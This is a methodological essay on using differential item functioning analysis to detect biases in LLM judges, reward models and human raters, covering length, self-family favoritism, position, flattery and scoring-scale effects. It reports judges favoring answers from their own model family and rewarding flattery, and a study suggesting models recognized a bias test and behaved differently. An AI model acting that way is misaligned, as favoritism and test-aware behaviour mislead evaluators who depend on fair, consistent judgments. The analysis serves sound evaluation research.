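| | People | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity, SciArena | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Number of citations, SciArena | −3.5 | −2.1 | +1.4 | −0.4 | −12.8 |
| Unique content, SciArena | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |
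| Length, SciArena | −1.2 | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | 0.0 |
| Length, ResearchQA | +21.4 | +9.1 | +11.2 | +5.9 | Not significant |

On SciArena, people's preferences for diversity and unique content are weaker than every judge's. People may care less about these features, but their votes could also be noisier or depend more on qualities the model doesn't measure, either of which would shrink all their coefficients. A grade for each answer would help separate these explanations, because the regression could then estimate each group's sensitivity to quality directly.

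People's preference for longer answers was 11 points weaker than Llama's on SciArena but 12 points stronger on ResearchQA. Judging from the published confidence intervals, this difference between the datasets is more than four standard errors, even after allowing for dependence between a judge's two verdicts on the same pair. It looks like context-specific bias, but it could also arise because the datasets differ in their annotators, their AI systems and the amount of text that one standard deviation represents.

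ResearchQA also shows why coefficients need to be compared directly. When an answer's inline citations did not match its reference list, people penalized it by 10.1 points per standard deviation, while the effect was not significant for any of the four judges. Llama's estimate of +0.1 was about 2.5 standard errors from the people's, but Gemma's estimate of −2.3 was only about 1.9 standard errors away. So although the effect was significant for people and not for Gemma, these results don't establish that the two differ.

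Within SciArena, the study reports only effects averaged over prompts. Its final models for Gemma and Qwen do allow the length effect to vary among six types of question, such as requests to explain a concept or describe a method. The procedure for removing unnecessary terms kept these interaction terms, which suggests that the effect varies somewhat, but the published tables don't give an estimate for each question type.

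### Bridge

Maia Polo and colleagues call their model Bridge. They fitted it to six LLM judges on 2,780 scored responses from BigGen Bench, a set of varied tasks, and on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Writing J for the judge's score and H for people's, both on a logit scale, the model is

J = b·H + c·x

For pairs, J and H measure how strongly the judge and people, respectively, prefer one response over the other, and x measures how much more of a feature that response has. A positive c means the judge gives the feature more weight than people do. The researchers get J from the probabilities the judge assigns to each verdict. They can't observe H, so they rearrange the equation and predict the human votes from (J − c·x) / b.

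In DIF terms, people are the reference group and the judge's own score is the matching variable. Bridge has no separate measure of quality. It tests whether people still tend to prefer longer answers among pairs with the same judge score.

Every judge appeared to favor length less than people do, with length coefficients from −0.39 to −0.83 on BigGen Bench and from −0.54 to −2.05 on Chatbot Arena. On Chatbot Arena, people also valued creative and engaging answers more, while the judges put more weight on bold text. Maia Polo and colleagues think the contrast with AlpacaEval probably arises because they analyzed individual responses instead of whole systems.

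Errors in the matching variable could also explain part of it. Suppose length has no direct effect on people's choices or the judge's scores, and the judge's score is true quality plus an independent error with the same variance as quality. If length and quality each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.3, Bridge will estimate c at about −0.33. When two answers have the same judge score, the longer one is better on average, so people choose it more often and the judge appears biased against length. Noisy grades produce false DIF in the same way.

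The pattern across judges fits this explanation. On Chatbot Arena, the length coefficient varies almost fourfold among the six judges, but it is always 1.5 to 1.7 times the coefficient for creativity. All six fits predict the same human votes, so a human preference that none of the judges' scores captures would appear in all six, in similar proportions. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that the judges share biases inherited from similar training.

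In one check, they subtracted a formatting feature from a judge's scores, and the estimate of c fell by exactly 1, as intended. The algebra guarantees that result whether or not the original estimate was right, so the check can't confirm the estimate.

Among these studies, only Bridge comes with separate estimates by prompt type. Maia Polo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort the Chatbot Arena prompts into technical and non-technical ones, then fitted the model to each group. These are some of the coefficients:

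| Judge | Length, non-technical | Length, technical | Coherence, non-technical | Coherence, technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.55 | −0.60 | −0.03 | −0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.09 | −1.03 | −0.10 | −1.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.45 | −1.10 | −0.24 | −1.19 |

After correction for multiple tests, some of the coefficients for non-technical prompts were significant, but none of those for technical prompts were. Maia Polo and colleagues say this suggests that judges and people differ mainly on subjective, non-technical prompts, though they warn that splitting the data reduced statistical power.

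The estimates don't support that conclusion for length. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini each have almost the same length coefficient on both kinds of prompt, so the change in significance mostly reflects smaller samples. In a check on a random half of the Chatbot Arena data, the method recovered only 46% of the effects that were significant in the full data. A real difference is more plausible for coherence, where the gap is larger on technical prompts. But with more than 30 features and several judges, some large changes will occur by chance. A single model that let each feature's effect vary with the prompt type would test the changes directly.

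### Judges and their own model families

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges favor answers from their own model family. They used four families of open-weight models and 194 prompts. For each prompt, one judge from each family compared answers from all six pairs of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge rated its own answers.

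Their model splits the average support that a judge gives a family's answers into additive parts:

support = average + judge + strength of the answering family + interaction

The strength term plays the part of quality, and the interaction is the DIF. A natural way to look for favoritism is to ask whether a judge supports its own family more than it supports the others. That comparison mixes the two terms, because a judge from a strong family should prefer that family's answers. Awuni and colleagues instead hold the answering family constant and compare the judges:

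| Answering family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference | Own judge's support for it, minus its support for other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 | +16.0 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.3 | +5.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 | +5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 | −0.4 |

The Qwen and Yi judges favor their own families by the same amount, although the last column makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look neutral. The difference between the columns is the distinction between impact and DIF. Qwen's answers were the strongest, which exaggerated its bias in the last column, and Yi's were the weakest, which hid its bias.

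Logistic regressions gave a similar result. Sharing a family added 0.27 logits of support with no controls, and 0.30 with controls for estimated strength, length, similarity of style and task category. The strength estimates came from the judges under test, so Awuni and colleagues also used 248 pairs on which two human annotators agreed. Adding the human verdict changed the coefficient only from 0.37 to 0.38. This is useful evidence against quality as the explanation, although the annotators agreed on only 66.5% of all the pairs they labeled.

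Swapping the order of the answers also changed the judges' choice of winner in 55% of pairs. Random mistakes can't explain this, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. Gemma's rate was 79%, which implies that it mostly chose whichever answer came first. The study counts a pair as a tie if the winner changes, so position bias doesn't inflate the family preference but may hide some of it.

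The main results are averages over 12 task categories. The regression has a term for category but no interaction between category and favoritism. Each comparison also enters the regression twice, once from each answer's side, so average support is 50% in every category and the category term explains almost nothing. The study does report favoritism by prompt source. It was 3.9 points on WildBench, which contains difficult requests from real users, and 7.7 points on the other two sources. A rough calculation from the overall confidence interval puts that difference at about two standard errors, so it deserves a follow-up but is not strong evidence that favoritism varies by source.

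### Models with a term for each judge

The judge-aware ranking model of Xu and colleagues multiplies the difference in strength between two systems, which represents the difference in quality, by each LLM judge's own sensitivity. The model has no terms for response features or prompt type, so in DIF terms it allows only non-uniform differences between judges. A judge that prefers long answers can therefore distort the model's estimates. If the systems that write longer answers are also the better ones, that judge will seem unusually sensitive and its votes will get extra weight.

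Allowing for differences in judges' sensitivity improved the rankings. In simulations where judges differed, the standard Bradley–Terry model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true strengths less often as the data grew, while the new model's coverage stayed near 95%. With ten judges and 20 systems from Chatbot Arena, the rank correlation with human votes rose from 0.970 to 0.996. GPT-4 moved from third place to first, but its score of 0.728 was practically tied with Claude-v1's 0.725.

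Xu and colleagues also report narrower confidence intervals on the Chatbot Arena data, averaging 0.264 in the new model and 0.278 in the old one. That comparison is misleading because the two models use different scales. The systems' scores span 1.31 units in the new model and 1.93 in the old one, so the new intervals are wider relative to that spread. All the results average over prompts, and Xu and colleagues leave sensitivity that varies by task to future work.

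Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe a Bayesian model that has a feature as well:

logit P(first system preferred) = (pair of systems) + (rater) + δ × (difference in length)

Each rater, human or LLM, has a separate δ drawn from a common distribution, so estimates for raters with few judgments also use data from the other raters. Each pair of systems has its own term, which serves as a proxy for quality and allows the model to represent circular preferences. The model does not include prompt type, so it estimates each rater's average length preference across prompt types.

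For scores, the same framework includes a term for each combination of rater and test question. Replacing the questions with prompt types would test for context-specific severity. Dubois and colleagues use only simulated data, so their examples show how to fit and read such models but provide no evidence about real judges.

### What DIF adds to ordinary regression

The logistic DIF test is a regression, so a project could reasonably ignore the DIF literature and fit one of these models. Regression handles continuous features, repeated judgments by one rater, and many features at once. Bridge started with 47 features, too many for a Mantel-Haenszel table.

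The studies differ most in what they hold constant:

| Study | Stand-in for quality | Does the bias vary with prompt type? |
|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | System strength, adjusted for difficulty | No |
| *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* | System strength | In some fits, but only averages reported |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | The judge's own score | Separate fits for two types |
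| Awuni and colleagues | Family strength, checked against human verdicts | No, but split by prompt source |
| Xu and colleagues | System strength | No |
| Dubois and colleagues | Relative strength of each pair of systems | No |

DIF analysis requires the analyst to choose and justify a matching variable, and the same reasoning helps in deciding which controls belong in a regression. When Awuni and colleagues added a measure of how predictable each answer was to the judge, the same-family coefficient fell from 0.30 to 0.12. A judge that prefers an answer because its wording is familiar is still biased, so 0.30 is the better estimate of the bias, even though predictability looks like another control for quality in a table of results. The drop is a clue to the cause of the bias. Awuni and colleagues similarly decline to treat it as proof of a mechanism, and they note that familiarity may also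 reflect quality the judge values.

Size thresholds are the second addition, though the ETS limits need adjusting. A same-family coefficient of 0.30 logits equals a delta of 0.71, which falls in category A, little or no DIF. But Awuni and colleagues note that their average lift of 6.7 percentage points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighboring systems in AlpacaEval's top ten. A leaderboard needs a stricter limit because ETS set its limits for single questions, which each contribute little to a test score, but a judge's favoritism affects every comparison involving its family.

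Dubois and colleagues suggest treating differences within about ±0.18 logits as too small to matter. The ETS limit of 1.0 on the delta scale is wider, at about ±0.43 logits. Dubois and colleagues also require the whole uncertainty interval to fall inside their range before the analyst calls two raters equivalent. If both groups choose the longer answer half the time, that takes about 950 independent judgments per group, even when the estimated difference is exactly zero. The ETS rule puts any non-significant result in category A, so a prompt type with 20 judgments would usually be placed there.

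Anchor theory matters most when a regression's zero point looks natural. Awuni and colleagues' model makes the interactions for each answering family sum to zero across the judges. If all four judges overrated Qwen's style, that shared bias would be included in the estimate of Qwen's strength. Bridge sets its zero at human preferences, although Maia Polo and colleagues say a project could use another standard. If those preferences come from crowd workers who overrate long medical answers, a sound judge will have a negative length coefficient on medical answers, and correcting the judge toward the crowd would make its ratings worse.

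The analyst should fit a regression and plan it as a DIF analysis. This means naming the matching variable and the anchor, setting the smallest effect size that matters, and including interaction terms between rater group and prompt type from the start.

### Direct applications of DIF to pairwise data

None of these studies runs a Mantel-Haenszel test, or any other formal DIF test, on pairwise preferences by prompt type. The nearest proposal, *Subgroup-Blind DIF Harness for LLM Judges* (Assuncao, 2026), concerns scores and describes a system for checking LLM graders of students' work. The system would match responses on human grades of competence, then test whether the LLM grader marks down non-standard dialects, second-language phrasing or unusual but valid reasoning. The grader would never see which group a student belongs to.

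The design sorts results into categories A, B and C, but only when the difference hurts the focal group. It adds a test with pairs of equally competent responses in different styles, and it does not allow a grader to be certified on synthetic evidence. Assuncao gives no results, so there is not yet evidence that this plan for DIF analysis of LLM graders works.

The SciArena data would already support a test on pairs. They include human votes and four judges' verdicts on the same 12,249 pairs, which span six question types. An analyst could treat each pair as its own stratum, as in the shortcut described earlier, and calculate an odds ratio for each question type from the pairs on which a judge and people disagree.

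If the question types were equally common and a judge disagreed with people on 35% of pairs, each type would supply about 710 disagreements. That would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two types if one's odds ratio were about 1.35 times the other's. The Chatbot Arena sample with 32 LLM judges covers more varied prompts but has fewer pairs in each category. The data on model families are even sparser, with about 16 prompts per task category, so favoritism would have to differ by roughly 11 percentage points between two categories to be reliably detected.

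If a judge chooses longer answers more often than people do, a paired test on SciArena would not show whether the judge is biased toward longer answers or the people are careless. A careful judge would also choose longer answers more often than careless people do on question types where longer answers are usually better. To separate the two explanations, specialists would have to grade a sample of pairs from each question type, including some in which the shorter answer is better.

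## Controlled experiments that trace a flagged difference to its cause

A DIF flag on medical prompts shows that crowd workers and experts judge differently when measured quality is the same, but not why. The crowd workers may prefer length itself, a confident tone, or the fuller explanations that long answers often contain. These features tend to occur together in ordinary data, so an experimenter has to change them one at a time to separate their effects.

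### Edited pairs

In an edited pair, both responses have the same content and differ in one feature, like the terse and elaborated versions that Xu and colleagues used. The two versions are equally good by construction, so the analyst needs no grades to match on. In the earlier model of two kinds of bias, the quality difference d is zero, which leaves

logit P(longer version chosen) = δ

If two versions of an answer are equally good, a rater who picks the longer one 62% of the time has a length bonus of about 0.5 logits. Carelessness can't explain this preference, because careless choices between equally good answers would favor neither length.

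If an edit changes quality, two groups of raters can choose the edited version at different rates even when neither has a length bias. Suppose padding an answer makes it tedious and lowers its quality by 1 logit. Experts with no length bias then pick the padded version 27% of the time, and equally unbiased crowd workers who are half as sensitive to quality pick it 38% of the time. An analyst who assumed equal quality would conclude that the crowd workers favor length by 0.5 logits more than the experts do. But lower sensitivity can only move choices toward 50%, so a rater who picks the padded version 60% of the time must like something about it.

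Edits can also fail unnoticed. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a set of Turkish and English answers in which a shared limit on output length cut some of the deliberately false answers to a few words. This produced a statistically robust but spurious effect of 32 points. Someone should read a sample of the edited answers before any rater sees them.

The same approach works for influences outside the response. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six language models after viewing a web page that accurately described, overstated or understated the model's ability. The description changed their ratings of the model.

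### Flattery, verbosity and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used edited pairs to compare human preferences with those of four reward models and three LLM judges. It tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 prompts to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the results to remove it. Both versions in a pair were therefore rewrites, which reduces the risk that raters react to traces of the rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference.

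The reward models picked the wordier version 60.1% of the time, and people picked it 33.7% of the time. The odds ratio is about 3, or 2.55 on the ETS delta scale, well above the 1.5 threshold for the largest category. Since people usually rejected the wordier version, the edit probably lowered quality, but insensitivity to that drop alone can't explain why the reward models picked it more than half the time. Insensitivity could explain the jargon result, where the reward models picked the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time and people picked it 20.9% of the time. The LLM judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

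Bharadwaj and colleagues trace these preferences partly to imbalances in the reward models' training data. That explanation fits lists better than length. When only one of two training responses used a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. But in a sample of training pairs, they chose the longer response only 44.6% of the time and the shorter one 51.6%, so the reward models' preference for longer responses did not come simply from copying those choices.

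The study tested each feature on only one type of prompt. It tested length, lists and jargon on general questions from Chatbot Arena, flattery on prompts that expressed an opinion, and vagueness on questions about language-processing research. A stronger preference for vagueness than for length could therefore come from the feature or from the prompts.

### The CALM framework

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CALM, an automated framework that tests LLM judges for 12 biases. For most of these biases, the judge compares two answers, then compares them again after a language model has changed one answer or the instructions. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same. The researchers also repeated the comparison with no change to get a baseline consistency rate.

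The share of verdicts that change after a manipulation should be compared with the share that change when the same question is repeated. Lengthening an answer without adding information changed 11.6% of Qwen2's verdicts and 2.3% of GPT-4o's, while repetition changed under 1% for both, so length clearly affected Qwen2. Telling GPT-4-Turbo that an answer's author belonged to a particular social group changed 14.5% of its verdicts, but repeating the question changed 14.4%. Because these rates are almost equal, they are no evidence of bias, even though GPT-4-Turbo's robustness rate of 0.855 (the share of verdicts that did not change) looks worse than Qwen2's 0.884 for length.

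Robustness rates also don't show the direction of a bias. Some judges disliked very long answers and others liked them, and both reactions lower the rate. A DIF analysis would record how often an answer wins before and after it is lengthened.

Ye and colleagues report that bias was stronger on their alignment data, which covers topics such as code and role-playing, than on factual questions. But they tested length and emotional tone only on the factual questions, and position and false citations only on the alignment data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompt type.

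They suggest that the factual pairs had larger differences in quality, which left less room for bias to change the verdict. A constant bonus in logits shifts percentages most near 50%, so a judge with the same bias everywhere would change its verdict more often when the two answers are close in quality. To compare medicine with coding, an experimenter should make the same edit in both subjects and compare the shifts in logits.

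Results for one judge may not apply to another. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that stronger judges had less position and length bias but still had some. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length bias varied by model family and cautioned that a correction tuned to one company's models may not transfer.

### Length and information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide what makes an answer win into desirability, such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information it contains. Only information mass depends on length. They compared three styles of GPT-4 answer with AlpacaEval's usual reference answers, then with reference answers of similar length. The table shows how often GPT-4's answer won:

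| Style of answer | People, usual reference | LLM judge, usual reference | People, similar length | LLM judge, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality-enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Matching the lengths moved every win rate toward 50%, for both people and the judge. The judge also rated concise answers more favorably than people did, so these figures don't show that it favored length more than people did.

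Unlike edited pairs, these answers differ in content as well as length, because a concise answer usually leaves things out. They show how much of the apparent effect of length could come from content. The win rates pool AlpacaEval's general instructions, so they can't show whether length matters more for some types of prompt.

### Floors and ceilings

When raters give scores, the ends of the scale can create a false difference between prompt types. Suppose a crowd is 1 point more generous than experts on a scale from 1 to 5. On coding, the experts give every response a 3 and the crowd gives it a 4. On medicine, the experts give half the responses a 4 and half a 5, and the crowd gives them all a 5 because the scale stops there. The crowd's generosity appears to drop from 1 point on coding to 0.5 on medicine, although its standard hasn't changed.

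*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) points out that floors, ceilings and rounding create interactions between conditions even when the underlying scores are additive. High scores are common enough for this to matter. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-V3 gave the top score to more than half of the responses in one dataset.

*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for whether AI systems encourage users to become emotionally attached to them, shows a floor effect in real data. Two LLM judges scored the same conversations, and the second judge rarely gave a 0. It gave the control conversations an average of 1.21, compared with 0.29 from the first judge. This left less room for the treatment conversations to score higher. The two judges ranked the AI systems almost identically (a correlation of 0.98), but their scores produced estimated effects with different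 signs in 7 of 24 comparisons.

To check whether the limits of the rating scale explain a difference, researchers can repeat the analysis on responses that score well away from those limits. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that prior scores mostly pulled judges' own scores down, then ran this check. Among 60 combinations of judge and task away from the ceiling, 50 still shifted downward, and the average change was −0.23 points, so the ceiling cannot fully explain the effect.

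Another remedy is a model for ordered categories, such as the cumulative logit model. *Difference-in-differences with ordinal data* (Hole and Ratcliffe, 2025) proposes an estimator of this kind for comparing changes between groups. No model can recover differences among responses that all received a 5, but preference pairs avoid the limits of the scale.

### Single ratings and side-by-side rankings

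The direction of a bias can also differ between scores and comparisons. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 language models judge 600 requests for financial help in which names signaled race and gender. When the models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Asian claimants 0.05 more. When they ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions below white claimants and Hispanic claimants 0.044 below. In the rankings, the interval for Hispanic claimants included zero and there was no effect for Black claimants, so only the results for Asian claimants are evidence of a reversal.

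*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether this conflict extends to hiring, lending and medical triage. The study sent 40,726 requests to five language models and did not find the conflict. None of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants', about half of Lukk's figure. The ranking difference was 0.008 positions, and the data ruled out a penalty larger than 0.052 positions. The ranking results for lending and triage were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of the size Lukk found.

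The conflict may depend on the materials or on the form of the ranking. Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's requests on their five models and found effects in the same directions, but with intervals that included zero. They also allowed tied ranks, and part of the original reversal may come from forcing models to rank one equal candidate above another. A company that trains on pairwise choices should therefore test those choices for bias, because they may be biased even when single scores show no bias.

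Their study also shows that an experiment can easily lose its matching. In a side test of different wordings, the schedule accidentally assigned weaker applications to the Black names, with an average baseline score of 2.96 instead of 3.39. As a result, Black applicants' ratings seemed to fall by 0.32 points relative to white applicants'. Comparing the same applications reduced the effect to −0.01.

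Raters may also behave differently when they can see that two items are nearly identical. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among claimants. The typical model split the money equally every time when only race differed, but in 2% of cases when the claimants' stories differed too. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that the models may have recognized a bias test. Vohra and Ravikiran found that their models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so identical content could be enough to produce ties.

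An experimenter can avoid this problem by comparing each version of an edited answer with the same third answer, in separate sessions. If the short version beats the third answer 50% of the time and the long version beats it 62% of the time, the length bonus is again about 0.5 logits.

### Error or legitimate taste

An experiment can show that a confident tone causes the crowd to prefer an answer, but not whether the crowd is wrong to prefer it.

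One view is that ratings should follow a single standard of quality. An answer that gives the wrong dose is wrong no matter who reads it, and it still endangers a patient who finds it reassuring. A reward model also gives each response one score, so if the developer doesn't choose a standard, the score will reflect whatever mixture of standards the raters applied. And if every preference is legitimate, no rater can be biased, and a DIF analysis has no bias to find.

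The opposing view starts from rating indeterminacy, meaning that several verdicts on the same pair of responses may be correct. For example, a patient might ask how to tell a parent about a diagnosis and receive one blunt answer and one gentle one. Raters told to pick the more helpful answer could reasonably choose either. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which different groups of users consistently preferred different responses.

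Forced choices hide this kind of disagreement. Suppose that in 60 of 100 pairs both answers are fully acceptable, and in the other 40 one answer is clearly better. The better answer is the longer one in half of those 40 pairs, and both the crowd and the experts always choose it. In the 60 pairs where both answers are acceptable, the crowd picks the longer answer 80% of the time and the experts pick it 30% of the time. Overall, the crowd chooses the longer answer 68 times and the experts 38 times, an odds ratio of 3.5, although nobody has made a mistake. Letting raters mark both answers as acceptable would reveal that the groups differ only in which acceptable answer they prefer.

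Both views are right about some prompts, so a project has to decide case by case, and agreement with ordinary people is not enough to justify a decision. Lukk found that language models gave $691 less to people whose need had a stigmatized cause, such as drinking, than to people whose need came from a less blameworthy choice. People are known to judge need in a similar way, but Lukk doubts that AI systems should copy them.

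A practical test is to show experts both answers, point out the feature that drove the crowd's choice, and ask whether it is a good reason for choosing that answer, given the purpose of the ratings. Doctors will probably reject the reason if the crowd preferred an answer because it sounded certain, but they may accept it if the crowd preferred an answer because it explained the warning signs in plain words, even if they would have chosen the other answer themselves.

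Experts can also defend their own habits, such as a taste for technical language, so the project should ask the original raters the same question. A rater who changes their mind after learning that the dose was wrong made an error by their own standard. If raters and experts still disagree after seeing the same facts, whoever sets the purpose of the ratings has to choose between them, much as review panels do for test questions.

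### Following up one flagged prompt type

Suppose an analysis has flagged medicine because, as in the earlier example, the gap between the crowd's and the experts' preference for longer answers is 0.81 logits wider there than on coding. The company first repeats the analysis on new pairs that both groups judge. Flagged estimates tend to be too large because overestimates are more likely to be flagged, so the company plans for a true difference of 0.5 logits. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size requires about 500 independent judgments per group on each prompt type. If the difference disappears, the company has no reason to change its labels.

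If the difference remains, the company edits the suspected feature. Long medical answers also tend to sound more confident, so it tests length and confidence separately, with 400 edited pairs for each combination of feature and subject. These are invented results:

| Edited version chosen | Medicine, crowd | Medicine, experts | Coding, crowd | Coding, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, same tone | 52% | 49% | 51% | 50% |
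| More confident, same length | 68% | 50% | 52% | 49% |

The flagged difference comes from how confident the answers sound, not how long they are. The crowd's extra preference for confident answers is 0.63 logits larger on medicine than on coding, which is 3.1 standard errors from zero. For length, the difference is 0.08 logits. A correction for length would have penalized thorough medical answers without penalizing confident mistakes.

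Next, specialists from outside both rater groups review 120 real medical pairs in which the crowd chose the more confident answer and the experts chose the other. In 70 pairs, the specialists find a factual error only in the confident answer. In 35, they consider both answers acceptable, and in 15 they side with the crowd. When the company shows the crowd raters the 70 errors, the raters withdraw their choice in 60 cases. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from crowd error, but the company should record the 35 pairs with two acceptable answers as ties instead of replacing the crowd's choices with the experts'.

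Because the raters recognize their mistakes, retraining is the first remedy to try. The company could teach them to check doses and warnings before choosing, then test them on new edited pairs. In some of these pairs, the confident answer should also be the better one, to catch raters who have merely learned to distrust confidence.

Bharadwaj and colleagues saw a similar overcorrection when they retrained reward models with added examples in which an answer with the unwanted feature lost to one without it. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before retraining, the models had not favored lists or flattery more than people did.

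If retraining fails, the company can give expert labels more weight. With 800 crowd labels and 200 expert labels on medicine, counting each expert label four times would reduce the average bonus for confidence from about 0.6 logits to 0.4 but wouldn't eliminate it. Reweighting is more effective when the problem is which cases people rated. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan et al., 2026) combines human ratings from an unrepresentative sample with ratings from language models playing human personas, and its estimates remain valid if the reweighting model is good enough.

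The last resort is to drop the crowd's medical labels and train on the expert ones, which may leave too little medical data. The company should drop all of the crowd's labels on the affected pairs, including the ones that look right. If it dropped only the labels where the confident answer won, the reward model would learn from the remaining crowd labels that confident medical answers always lose.
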